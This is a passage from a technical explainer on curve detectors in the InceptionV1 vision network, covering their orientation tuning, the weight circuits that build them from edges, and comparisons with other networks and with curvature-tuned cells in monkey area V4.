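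Because the units respond to curves of so many radii, and even partially to straight edges, the researchers tested whether any shape with the right orientation would activate them. They used angles made of two straight lines and varied them in much the same way as the curves.

A plot of the unit's responses to angles showed two narrow bands, one for each line of the angle. In each band, one of the two lines ran in the same direction as part of the unit's preferred curve. The unit responded most strongly where the bands met, where the whole angle most resembled that curve. It responded more weakly to angles in which one line matched the curve but the other inhibited the unit.

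The researchers then drew a series of shapes that gradually changed from an angle into a curve. The strongest response rose with each step, and the space between the two bands filled in. Rounding a corner adds the directions that lie between those of its two lines, so more of the shape matches the unit's preferred curve.

A curve detector therefore responds to a corner as it would to an incomplete curve. Similarly, the corner unit worked by hand earlier responded weakly to a single edge because an edge is half of a corner. Gorton also found a spectrum from angular to curved among mixed3b's "divots and corners", so the network doesn't seem to separate the two shapes sharply.

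A weak response from a curve detector is ambiguous, since it could come from a faint curve, a curve at a slightly different orientation, a sharp corner or a straight edge. Cammarata and colleagues don't count responses to edges and angles as a second function, because any unit that detects curves by adding up edges would respond to them a little. That is reasonable, but if selectivity is defined more strictly as responding to only one kind of thing, the units are selective only when they respond strongly.

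### Whether the units cover every orientation

To test whether the curve detectors form a family, the researchers took photographs that excited one detector, rotated them and recorded the responses of all ten units. Each unit's response was roughly bell-shaped around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response faded, another's rose. The test also helps show that the curves cause the responses. Rotating a photograph of a clock changes the orientation of its curves but leaves the clock in the picture, so a unit that detected clocks in general would probably keep responding.

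The drawn curves allowed a more even test. The researchers plotted the results as radial tuning curves, in which the direction from the centre shows the curve's orientation and the distance from the centre shows how strongly the unit responded. If a unit responds to one range of orientations, its plot has a single petal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses the same kind of plot for curve features in vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

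For mixed3b, the petals point in many directions but leave two large gaps at the top of the plot and smaller ones at the bottom, so the ten units' preferred orientations aren't evenly spaced. If they were, they would be 36° apart. Unit 379's response falls to around zero about 45° from its preferred orientation, so evenly spaced units with similar ranges would overlap. "Double curve" units, which respond to two different orientations, help fill the gaps.

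Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, repeated the test with drawn curves and also found gaps in the orientations covered. Gorton first had to correct small errors in one processing step of a widely used copy of the network, because they significantly changed its behaviour. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, whose authors include Cammarata, also describe the original units as covering orientation coarsely, with gaps. The evidence clearly supports a family of units that detect the same shape at different orientations, but the claim that these ten units span all orientations is only roughly true.

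### Curve units in three successive layers

InceptionV1 has curve units in several consecutive layers, so researchers can follow how one kind of feature develops. In conv2d2, some units respond to several small curves nested inside one another, and others respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it. The researchers count the second kind as curve units because they also respond to curves. Units that respond to a single curve appear in mixed3a, and mixed3b has cleaner versions.

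Units in different layers differ most clearly in how they respond to a curve rotated by 180°. Units in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond most strongly to one range of orientations and weakly to the opposite range. Cammarata and colleagues call the weaker response an "echo". The mixed3b units have no echoes.

An echo suggests that a unit is still partly an edge detector. Turning an arc by 180° reverses its bend, but the middle of the arc still runs in the same direction. A unit that mainly detects an edge in that direction will respond to both arcs, while one that detects the bend will respond to only one. Gorton found the same distinction among mixed3b features in the later study of rotated and mirrored images. A line feature matched itself after half a turn, but curve features did so only after a full turn.

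Receptive fields probably explain part of the change. Over a width c, an arc of radius r departs from a straight line by

h = r − √(r² − (c/2)²)

For the 60-pixel radius that Olah and colleagues give for mixed3b's curves, this works out as follows:

| Layer | Widest receptive field (pixels) | Departure from a straight line (pixels) | Response to the opposite curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | 19 | 0.8 | Weak |
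| mixed3a | 59 | 8 | Weak |
| mixed3b | 91 | 21 | None |

A conv2d2 unit can hardly detect which way a gentle curve bends, because the curve is almost a straight edge within the unit's receptive field. It can do so only for much tighter curves. But size can't be the whole explanation, because a bend of 8 pixels should be easy to detect and the mixed3a units still have echoes.

This is direct evidence that selectivity increases with depth, at least for one shape over three layers of one network. The semantic level hardly changes, because the units detect curves in all three layers, but the deeper units are better at excluding a similar shape that bends the other way.

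Fel and colleagues offer a different explanation for the echoes. They trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder in which each feature can use up to 16 directions in a layer's activity instead of one, and found a single feature that stayed active for curves at every orientation. They split the variation in its activity across orientations into parts that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn, which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the total. The twice-per-turn part is the same for a curve and the same curve rotated 180 degrees, and they argue that units with echoes are responding to this part. To check that it wasn't noise, they fed the feature an artificial input containing only the once-per-turn part plus random noise, and the share of the twice-per-turn part fell from 18.3% to 0.04%.

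The test rules out noise, but it doesn't show that mixed3b has hidden echoes. A narrow response to one orientation also contains components that repeat two or three times per turn. For example, if θ is the angle from the preferred orientation, cos θ falls to zero at 90°, but cos θ + cos 2θ falls to zero at 60°. At 180°, the two terms of the sum cancel, so there is no echo. The same component can therefore produce an echo in one unit and help narrow the response of another.

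The trend can't be followed much further, because the next layer mostly uses curves to detect other things. For example, unit 406 of mixed4a responds to the rims of cups and pans in photographs, though it looks at first like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds at two other angles.

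## How the network computes a curve from edges

A curve unit in mixed3b receives input only from mixed3a, so the weights between these two layers contain the whole last step of the computation. Olah and colleagues examined these weights in *Zoom In* and found that most of the strong connections come from mixed3a's line units and its less selective curve units.

### The pattern in the weights

The weights from one mixed3a unit to one mixed3b curve unit form a 5-by-5 grid, with one weight for each relative position. When both units respond most to curves in the same orientation, the large positive weights trace out the curve, and the weights around them are small and negative or close to zero. An early curve unit therefore raises the later unit's response when it detects a piece of contour that runs in the same direction as the later unit's curve at that point. When the early unit responds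 most to a curve that bends the opposite way, the weights along the same path are negative. If the two orientations are slightly different, the positive weights are often larger towards the end of the curve that more closely matches the early unit's orientation.

The grid is small compared with the curves these units prefer. Its positions are 8 pixels apart and span 32 pixels. Over that distance, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels departs from a straight line by only about 2 pixels, or a quarter of a grid step, but its direction turns by 31°. The positions of the active inputs are therefore nearly the same for such an arc as for a straight line. Most of the information about the bend must come from which orientations the mixed3a units detect at each end, and from how well those units already separate one bend from the other.

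The earlier steps, from edges to lines and small curves, work similarly. Wherever the network builds a longer shape from shorter pieces, the positive weights follow the shape's tangent. *Curve Detectors* suggests that the conv2d2 units for nested curves help later units respond to curves of many radii.

The wiring may also explain "combing", the extra response to short lines perpendicular to a curve. A curve unit has to distinguish a single contour from repeating stripes, and it can do this by responding less when parallel lines lie beside the contour. A positive weight from a perpendicular edge unit can produce this effect indirectly. Parallel stripes inhibit the edge unit, so the curve unit loses some excitation, but never more than the edge unit was supplying. As a side effect, real perpendicular lines excite the curve unit. Cammarata and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, though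 they think editing the weights could remove the stray lines from their curve tracings.

### A curve unit worked by hand

A unit with three input positions is enough to show how the positive and negative weights work together. Suppose its preferred curve is an arch. From left to right, the arch slopes up, runs level and then slopes down. Each position has a weight of +1 for the matching direction. The two outer positions also have a weight of −1 for the mirror-image slope, and the bias is −0.5:

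response = max(0, (up₁ − down₁) + level₂ + (down₃ − up₃) − 0.5)

The term up₁ is the strength of an upward-sloping edge at the left position, and the other terms are named the same way. An arch matches at all three positions, giving 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. An upside-down arch matches only in the middle and has the wrong slope at both ends, giving 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. A level straight line is halfway between the two slopes, so we assume it activates both sloping inputs at half strength at each end. Those inputs cancel, leaving 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

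The table compares this unit with two versions that have no negative weights:

| Input | With negative weights, bias −0.5 | Without, bias −0.5 | Without, bias −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Straight line | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Upside-down arch | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Arch at half contrast | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Upside-down arch at twice the contrast | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The example ranks the three shapes in the same order as the measurements of unit 379. That unit's totals before the ReLU were highest for matching curves, near zero for straight lines and most negative for curves that bend the wrong way. Only the order is meaningful, because the weights and bias are invented. A bias of −1, for instance, would give the straight line a total of 0. A corner shaped like a tent would activate the two outer positions but not the middle one, for a total of 1.5. This fits the finding that curve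 detectors respond more weakly to angles than to curves.

Without negative weights, the unit responds weakly to the upside-down arch, much like the "echoes" in conv2d2 and mixed3a. A more negative bias removes the echo at normal contrast, but the unit then fails to respond to a faint arch and still responds to a high-contrast upside-down arch. Negative weights remove the echo at any contrast. Inhibition from opposite curves may therefore partly explain why mixed3b's curve units have no echoes.

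### One pattern at many orientations

The ten curve units have similar wiring, except that each one's weights are rotated to fit its preferred orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, compared the weights between four curve units in the earlier layer and four in the later one, at orientations 90° apart. Each later unit had positive weights from the early unit with the same orientation and negative weights from the early unit with the opposite one. From one pair to the next, the grid of weights turned along with the units. In symbols,

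w(α + φ, β + φ, R·u) ≈ w(α, β, u)

where w is the weight from an early unit with orientation α to a later unit with orientation β, u is the relative position, and R rotates that position by the angle φ. Anyone who understands the weights of one curve unit therefore understands roughly how the others work too.

Convolution makes a unit use the same weights at every position, but InceptionV1 doesn't require different units to have rotated copies of the same weights. This symmetry emerged during training and is only approximate. Olah and colleagues chose the four units for their clean weights and even spacing, so the example shows the pattern at its clearest. They warn that a unit in a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception. A square grid matches itself only when rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, so units at other angles can only approximate a rotated copy.

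The family of curve detectors may not have a natural size. Gorton used a sparse autoencoder to find additional curve features that fill some of the gaps between the ten units' orientations. Fel and colleagues argue that the units and these extra features all read from one continuous representation of orientation. If so, ten is just the number of orientations that single units happen to sample.

As a further test, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half of the units had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to ignore rotation. They did not tune it, and its accuracy was very poor, but its version of mixed3b still learned curve, boundary, divot and fur detectors like those in the ordinary network. They regard this as a successful prediction. Because the design required the rotated copies, they are not evidence that the symmetry arises naturally.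 The design did not specify which shapes the network would copy, and curves were among those it learned.

### What else the network builds from curves

The curve detectors in mixed3a also feed units in mixed3b that detect other curved shapes. A circle unit has positive weights arranged in a ring, connecting it at each point to detectors for curves that bend towards the middle. The Circuits researchers call a unit "evolute" if the curves face away from the middle. A ring looks the same after any rotation, so both kinds of unit respond in much the same way however the image is turned, even though each of their inputs responds most to one orientation.

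Olah and colleagues found this kind of circuit at several sizes. The network combines tiny curves in conv2d2 into a small circle unit in mixed3a, mixed3a's curves into a medium-sized evolute unit in mixed3b, and mixed3b's curves into large circle and evolute units in mixed4a.

Mixed3b also has units for spirals, S-shapes and divots (sharp bends that stick out of an outline). An S-shape consists of two curves that bend in opposite directions, so an early curve unit that inhibits a plain curve detector could excite an S-shape unit if the curve is in the correct half of the S.

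Simple shapes don't always come before complex ones in the network. Units in the same layer don't take input from one another, so the network computes mixed3b's circles and clean curves in parallel, both from the rougher curves of mixed3a. The small circle unit in mixed3a comes a layer before the clean curve detectors. For these shapes, depth seems to depend at least as much on size as on complexity.

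As with corners, Hamblin and colleagues found that arcs of different sizes shared connections in the AlexNet unit for concentric circles, but arcs at different rotations depended on separate sets. This would be expected if the unit adds up separate inputs for the different parts of a circle. It doesn't establish whether those inputs come from curve units or from something simpler, such as lines.

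### Why the curve units share a branch

All 30 of the curve-related units in mixed3b, including the circles, spirals and S-shapes, are in the branch with 5-by-5 filters. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, point out that this branch has only 96 of the layer's 480 units. If the curve-related units were scattered at random, the probability that all 30 would land there is

(96/480) · (95/479) · … · (67/451) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²³

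The calculation treats the 30 units as a random sample from the layer, although researchers looked at the units before grouping them into families. But a result this extreme is hard to attribute to chance or to a few debatable labels.

Filter size is a more serious alternative, since a wide filter is better suited to a long contour, but it can't be the only reason curve units are grouped in a branch. According to the article, mixed3a also has a branch with 5-by-5 filters, and it contains no curve units. That branch specialises in colour, and its 32 units include all nine of the layer's detectors for black and white against colour.

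This detail also affects the earlier comparison of receptive fields. If mixed3a's curve units are in its narrower branches, their receptive fields are at most 43 pixels wide instead of 59. Across 43 pixels, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels departs from a straight line by about 4 pixels, about half as much as across 59, which would make the echoes in mixed3a less surprising.

The researchers suspect a feedback loop during training. The branch begins with 1-by-1 filters that compress mixed3a's 256 channels into 32, and its 5-by-5 filters receive only those 32. If the compressed channels happen to carry useful information about curves, the 5-by-5 filters can more easily learn curved shapes, and training then pushes the 1-by-1 filters to carry more of that information.

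A similar division appears in AlexNet, whose first two layers were split into two branches so that the network could run on two graphics processors. One branch learned mostly black-and-white Gabor filters and the other mostly colour detectors, and the same split appears when researchers retrain the network. InceptionV1's first two layers have no branches, but the strength of the connections between their units also divides them mainly into colour and black-and-white groups. Branches may therefore expose a grouping that would exist without them.

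Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied the 5-by-5 branches in later layers by training a sparse autoencoder on each layer from mixed4a to mixed4e and measuring how much of each feature came from units in a given branch. Features concentrated in mixed4a's 5-by-5 branch included complex geometric shapes. In mixed4b they were mainly animals in particular poses or positions, in mixed4c a mixture of poses and general animal features, and in mixed4d and mixed4e features of particular species.

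The evidence is looser than for mixed3b. Bozoukov gives examples instead of a complete classification, and trained on only the ten strongest positions in each image, which leaves out most of the background. For one animal feature in mixed4c, the 5-by-5 branch supplied about 40% of the "total norm", a measure of the feature's overall size. The paper doesn't specify how this share was calculated. If it was calculated from sums of squared weights, a feature spread evenly over the layer would score 12.5%, because the branch has 64 of the layer's 512 units. If the length of the branch's weights was instead divided by the length of all the feature's weights, an even spread would score 35%, and 40% would be barely above it.

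### What weights and a hand-built copy can prove

Weights are better evidence of composition than images of what each layer detects, because they show the connections between units directly. Every circle contains arcs, so an image optimised for a circle unit will contain them whether the unit gets its input from curve detectors or directly from short edges. Such images can therefore suggest that each layer builds on the last even if the network does something else. If the weights from early curve detectors to later ones had been tiny or scattered at random, the proposed circuit would have been wrong.

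The published grids do involve a simplification. To connect mixed3a directly to mixed3b, researchers multiply the weights on either side of the 32 compressed channels:

w(u) = Σ a(m) · c(m, u)

Here a(m) is the weight from a mixed3a unit to compressed channel m, and c(m, u) is the weight from that channel to the curve unit at position u. The formula leaves out the ReLU between the two steps. An opposite curve could lower the curve unit's response by activating a compressed channel with a negative outgoing weight, or by suppressing one with a positive outgoing weight. The product is negative in both cases, but suppression has no further effect once the channel reaches zero. *Visualizing Weights* justifies this shortcut on the grounds that compressed channels are often polysemantic and therefore hard to interpret individually.

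Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the curve circuit that suggested a second cause of strong responses, but they didn't know what many of the smaller weights do.

Building a copy can test whether the main pattern is enough. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, ending with curve detectors. The researchers based the weights on their understanding of the algorithm rather than copying them from the trained network, and the copy has around 50,000 parameters. *Curve Circuits* reports that the copy's responses to drawn curves roughly matched those of the learned units across a range of radii and orientations, but that the copy handled differences in colour and texture less well than they did.

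The copy shows that detectors for lines and early curves along the tangent, with the right inhibition, are enough to produce roughly this tuning. It doesn't prove that the learned units use only this procedure, because different sets of weights can produce similar responses to the same drawings.

Its weakness with colour and texture also suggests that some of the connections it leaves out matter. For example, Olah and colleagues found that colour changes across a line excite InceptionV1's line units, while colour changes along it inhibit them. Connections like these could help a later curve unit respond to a boundary between two colours as well as to a drawn line.

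Editing the learned weights would test the explanation more directly. Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what such an edit will do. If inhibition removes the echoes, deleting the negative weights from opposite curves should make a mixed3b curve detector start responding weakly to a curve rotated by 180°.

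## Curve and corner units in other networks and in monkey visual cortex

The curve circuit described so far comes from one trained network, InceptionV1. If other networks had no curve units, those in InceptionV1 would be a quirk rather than a normal step between edges and objects. Olah and colleagues report finding curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, and they show examples from AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNetV2-50, a relative of ResNet-50. They also saw a couple of the same low-level features in InceptionV3, in networks trained on Places365 (a collection of scene photographs) and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch on ImageNet.

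The article calls this evidence anecdotal and gives no tuning curves or unit counts for the other networks. It argues that a proper test would first show that several networks have a unit for the same feature. Correlated responses would not be enough, because the responses of a fur detector and a dog detector would also correlate. The test would then show that the weights leading to the unit follow the same pattern in each network.

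### Later tests of recurrence

Cadena and colleagues examined a unit in VGG-19 that is a good candidate for a relative of the curve units. It responds to a circular contour in the lower half of its receptive field and tolerates changes in the contour's size and colour but not its position. It is in the fifth convolutional layer, the depth at which Muratore and colleagues found the most information about corners in VGG-16.

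*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares single units across eight vision models, including classifiers, image generators and networks trained without labels. The method runs the same images through two models and correlates every unit in one with every unit in the other, over all images and positions. It keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches. It typically found about 50 shared concepts, including object contours, colours and parts such as heads.

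Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied a stricter version to vision transformers with up to 5 billion parameters, accepting only pairs in which each unit was the other's single best match. The number of matched units grew roughly as

matches = c · xᵅ

where x is the total number of units, c is a constant and α lies between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has only four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by 60%. Untrained networks produced few matches, so the procedure alone doesn't explain the result.

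These studies show that some single units recur, but they don't meet the standard that Olah and colleagues set. Both match units by correlation, and neither tests a matched unit with drawn curves. Papers also disagree about whether single units are the right thing to compare. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) argues that single units have no standard counterpart from one model to the next, while *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites tests in which one-to-one matching does better than chance.

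Researchers also find curves when they look for directions that span several units. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a "curves" feature shared by all the vision models it compares, although one of them, DINOv2, responds more strongly to large curves than the others do. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes an L-shaped corner feature in a transformer's first layer and curve features in its second, each for a particular angle. The corner feature fails to detect a corner that straddles two of the square patches into which the transformer divides its input. A convolutional unit doesn't have this problem, because it applies its filter at overlapping positions.

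### Curvature tuning in area V4

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article in the Circuits thread, points out that neuroscientists had found curve detectors in animals before the Circuits researchers studied them in networks. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from V4, an area midway along the macaque monkey's pathway for recognising shapes. The pathway starts in the primary visual cortex, where cells respond to edges, and ends in the inferotemporal cortex, where many cells seem to respond to categories such as faces and hands.

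Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor studied V4 in experiments published between 1999 and 2002, which Pasupathy (2006) summarises. They began with single angles and curves, and found that V4 cells were tuned to how sharp the contour was and which way it pointed. They then joined such pieces into closed shapes, and finally decoded shape from the combined responses of many cells.

Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, built 366 stimuli from sharp angles, convex curves and concave curves. They recorded from 109 cells while flashing each stimulus for half a second, usually five times. No cell responded to just one kind of overall shape. A typical cell might respond to crescents, triangles and teardrops that had a similar piece of contour at the same position around the shape's centre.

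Their model describes a cell by its preferred curvature and the position where it prefers to find it:

response = k · maxⱼ [exp(−(cⱼ − μc)² / 2σc²) · exp(−(aⱼ − μa)² / 2σa²)]

Each piece j of the outline has a curvature cⱼ, from −1 for a sharp concavity through 0 for a straight edge to 1 for a sharp convexity. Its position aⱼ is an angle around the centre, with 0° at the right and 90° at the top. The cell prefers curvature μc and position μa, the widths σc and σa set how strict those preferences are, and k is a scale factor. The cell's response depends only on the best-matching piece.

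For one cell, the best fit was a sharp convexity (μc = 1.0, σc = 0.42) at the bottom left (μa = 229.6°, σa = 26.7°). The model predicts these responses to a piece of contour at 225°, provided that nothing else in the outline matches better:

| Contour at the bottom left | Curvature | Share of maximum response |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp corner | 1.0 | 99% |
| Medium convex curve | 0.75 | 83% |
| Broad convex curve | 0.2 | 16% |
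| Concave curve | −0.3 | 1% |

Across all 109 cells, the median correlation between the model and the recordings was 0.46, so the model explained about a fifth of the variation in a typical cell's responses. Adding the curvature of the two neighbouring pieces raised the median to 0.57, or about a third of the variation. Some of the unexplained variation is noise, since most averages come from only five presentations. Pasupathy and Connor also moved the shapes to different positions for 33 cells, to check that a cell wasn't simply responding to light in one part of its receptive field. Responses weakened away from the centre, but a shape with the critical contour always produced the strongest response.

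More V4 cells preferred sharp convexities than any other kind of contour. There is therefore stronger evidence for corner cells in V4 than for corner units in InceptionV1. *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* used calcium imaging, which makes active cells visible under a microscope, to map where such cells lie in V4.

A V4 cell of this kind differs slightly from an InceptionV1 curve detector. A bump on top of a shape and a dent in its underside both have an arch-shaped outline, but the shape lies below the arch in one case and above it in the other. A curve detector whose response depends little on which side is filled should respond to both. In the V4 model they are opposites, because the bump is convex and at the top, while the dent is concave and at the bottom.

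### The same shapes shown to AlexNet

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested AlexNet much as a physiologist would test a monkey. They used the V4 stimuli, which they count as 51 shapes at up to eight rotations, or 362 images. The shapes were white on black and at most 32 pixels wide. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. For each of the network's 22,096 distinct units, they tried 16 values of each of the four tuning parameters, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the combination whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses.

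About 13% of the units didn't respond to any of the shapes and 7% responded to only one, so the researchers excluded from the comparison any units whose responses were sparser than those of V4 cells. The V4 cells were also a selected group. Pasupathy and Connor had isolated 409 cells, and often passed over those that seemed sensitive only to the orientation of a bar.

The study compares the layers' whole distributions of fit instead of counting the units above a cutoff. In every layer from the second onwards, the median correlation for the curvature model was somewhat higher than the V4 median of 0.48. This comparison favours the network because its responses have no noise. After a correction for noise in the recordings, the V4 median was higher than that of any layer. The first layer fit poorly, but only because most of the shapes were too big for its 11-pixel receptive fields.

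Fits improved only modestly with depth. Training made a larger difference. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, about 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, and none reached the upper range found in the trained network or in V4. The researchers also shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes to check that the model couldn't fit arbitrary responses. Shuffling reduced the share of units with correlations above 0.07 from 99% to 1%.

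### Tolerance of position

A unit that responds to a corner at the top of a shape should keep doing so when the whole shape moves. Pospisil and colleagues measured this with

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) · SD(pⱼ)

where pᵢ is the list of a unit's responses to all the shapes at position i, and both sums run over every pair of different positions. The score (TI stands for translation invariance) is 1 if the unit's preferences among the shapes are the same everywhere and 0 if they are unrelated from one position to the next.

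This score rose substantially with depth. Only the fifth convolutional layer and the three fully connected layers had medians about equal to or above the median of 39 V4 cells from another experiment. The test was also harder for deeper units, because the score covers only positions where the shapes fit inside the receptive field, which widens from 51 pixels in the second layer to 163 in the fifth.

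Unit 113 of the second layer shows why a good curvature fit isn't enough. With the shapes centred, it seemed to prefer a sharp convexity at the upper left. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but which shapes it preferred was almost unrelated to its earlier preferences. In photographs, it responded most to lines at one orientation. It had probably been responding to an edge that was part of a corner.

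Scores were much lower in the untrained network. Few of its fully connected units scored above the trained network's median for the same layer, even though both networks had the same convolutions and pooling. The architecture makes tolerance to changes in position possible, but the network still has to learn suitable weights.

The opposite trend that Cadena and colleagues found in VGG-19 doesn't contradict this result, because they used a different network and a different measure. They tested whether a unit's response stays near its maximum as a pattern moves, while TI measures whether the unit keeps the same preferences among shapes. Pospisil and colleagues also cite two studies of networks like AlexNet that found a weak trend or none. Those studies used yet another measure, which one of them averaged over several kinds of change.

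### What rises with depth

Of the three meanings of "specific", it is invariance that clearly rises with depth in these data, and only invariance to position. The curvature fit doesn't measure selectivity, because a unit can fit well while responding much more strongly to something else. Pospisil and colleagues used deconvnet pictures and photographs to examine the ten units in each layer that came closest to V4 cells on both measures. A few of them illustrate the problem:

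| Unit | Curvature fit | TI | What excites it in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer 2, unit 113 | 0.76 | 0.70 | Lines at one orientation |
| Convolutional layer 3, unit 156 | 0.67 | 0.79 | Lower borders of light objects, especially dogs' paws |
| Convolutional layer 5, unit 144 | 0.65 | 0.89 | Upward points, such as wolf ears and steeples |
| Final layer, unit 271 | 0.73 | 0.91 | Red wolves |

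The last of these units is the network's score for the category "red wolf". It fits the curvature model about as well as the unit for lines does, presumably because pointed ears raise the score. The semantic level appears to rise from one row to the next, but a handful of chosen units can't establish that trend.

If anything, the deeper units respond less exclusively to contours. For the ten units chosen in each layer, the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best drawn shape in convolutional layers 2 to 4, four to five times the response in the first two fully connected layers, and more than eight times in the last. The researchers suspect that texture, colour and background account for the difference. They consider the third to fifth convolutional layers the best place to look for counterparts of V4 cells, because units there often responded to parts of object boundaries.

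### Newer comparisons, and what the resemblance can prove

In *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models*, Chen, Srinath and Connor (2025) traced the inputs to units in AlexNet's third layer to form hypotheses about V4. They predict that V4 cells for three-dimensional shape depend almost entirely on brightness contrast and coarse detail, and that cells for flat shape depend more on colour contrast. If recordings confirm this, the network will have helped predict something new about the cortex, which is more convincing than a resemblance noticed afterwards.

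*Natural shape features facilitate object representation in cortical area V4* (Wube, Majaj and Oleskiw, 2026) compared outlines of natural objects with synthetic ones. A simple classifier using the activity of a group of V4 cells identified natural shapes twice as accurately as synthetic ones. Intermediate layers of AlexNet and VGG showed a weaker form of this advantage. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, natural local cues raised accuracy by 43.5% and natural global cues by 63.1%. These results describe groups of cells and units, so they don't show that ConvNeXt has single units with V4-like tuning.

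Other recent work makes V4 look less like a set of curve detectors. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that V4 cells respond most to images that combine curved contours with textures and colours, and that other, equally coherent images suppress these cells. Curvature tuning is also not unique to V4. In *Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages*, curved Gabor filters described individual cells better than the alternatives did in every area studied.

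The resemblance counts against curve units being an accident of one architecture. AlexNet was trained without the test shapes or any information about object boundaries, and the monkeys never learned ImageNet's categories. Pospisil and colleagues suggest that similar tuning arises in such different systems because boundaries are regular across natural images and useful for many tasks.

Similar tuning in a network and in V4 is weak evidence about how either one computes curvature. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* fitted two models to V4 recordings, one that goes straight from edges to shapes and one with a separate stage for the direction of curvature. Their median correlations were 0.72 and 0.71 on the data used for fitting, and 0.57 and 0.60 on new data, so very different circuits can evidently produce nearly the same tuning. *Compact deep neural network models of the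 visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2026) found that small networks could predict the responses of individual V4 cells, so a good match doesn't require a network as large as AlexNet.

The inhibition in InceptionV1's curve circuit is a specific reason to doubt that V4 uses the same circuit. In InceptionV1, an early curve unit can excite one later unit and inhibit another, whereas a cortical cell generally does one or the other. *Optotagging in primate cortex uncovers excitatory and inhibitory neuron specializations* reports that V4's inhibitory cells respond mainly to the orientation of bars, while many excitatory cells also respond to contour shape. If so, V4 may have few cells that could inhibit a curve detector specifically when the opposite curve appears.

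Finding V4-like units in a network also doesn't show that it recognises objects by their shape. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) found that small changes to local contours greatly reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks, while people still recognised the objects easily. They concluded that the networks had access to relations between nearby edges but not to the overall shape of an object.

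## What object units in later layers are built from

InceptionV1 shifts gradually from detecting shapes to detecting objects. Mixed3b already has crude head detectors alongside simple colour units, and in the next layer, mixed4a, it becomes hard to tell whether some units detect a shape or an object.

For example, unit 406 looks like a curve detector but responds to the rims of cups and pans. A circular rim seen from 30° above the horizontal appears as an ellipse half as tall as it is wide. Different parts of the ellipse bend in different directions, which may explain why the unit responds to curves facing upward and at two other angles.

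The researchers who studied the curve detectors prefer to call unit 406 a tilted-circle detector, but they describe such labels as a judgement call. They normally treat abstract shapes and physical objects as different kinds of things, and the two are easy to separate in most layers, but not in mixed4a. "Upward curve", "tilted circle" and "cup rim" all fit the unit to some extent, though they belong to different semantic levels. The label also affects how selective the unit seems, because responding at two other angles is a flaw in a curve detector but may be correct for a tilted-circle detector. Drawings of plain ellipses could help in choosing a label, since a unit that detects cups in particular should respond less to an ellipse without a cup.

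### Two circuits that combine parts

Olah and colleagues describe a unit in mixed4c that detects cars by combining the outputs of earlier units that detect wheels and car windows, much as a curve unit combines short pieces of contour. Wheels excite it at the bottom of its filter and windows at the top. Suppose each part has a weight of 1 in its expected place and 0 elsewhere, with a bias of −1. A car then gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while a wheel alone, a window alone or an upside-down car gives 0.

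The weights require only a rough vertical order, not the outline of a car. Neighbouring positions in mixed4c's input are 16 pixels apart, and the layer's widest filters span five positions, so the top and bottom of a filter are at most 64 pixels apart in a 224-pixel image.

The second circuit detects dog heads and spans four layers. ImageNet includes about a hundred kinds of dog, so InceptionV1 has many units for dog features. This circuit handles the two directions a head can face in three steps:

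1. Over three layers, the network keeps separate units for left-facing and right-facing heads, with mirrored connections.
2. At each layer, the left-facing units inhibit the right-facing ones in the next layer, and the reverse.
3. Units in the final layer take positive input from both sides, so they respond whichever way the head faces.

Units for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side of the neck. In the final step, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts can converge on the same point.

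A simplified calculation shows what the separate pathways achieve. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. If each pathway subtracts the other and the final unit adds the results, its response is

max(0, L − R) + max(0, R − L) = |L − R|

| Input | L | R | Separate pathways | Simple sum L + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-facing head | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right-facing head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
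| Jumble with features of both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both designs respond to a head facing either way, but the simple sum responds most to jumbled parts. Olah and colleagues use the term "unioning over cases" for detecting each direction separately and then combining the results. Complex Gabor units combine edges of opposite contrast in the same way. The researchers were surprised to find this pattern for dog heads, because the network could have detected heads facing either way by responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

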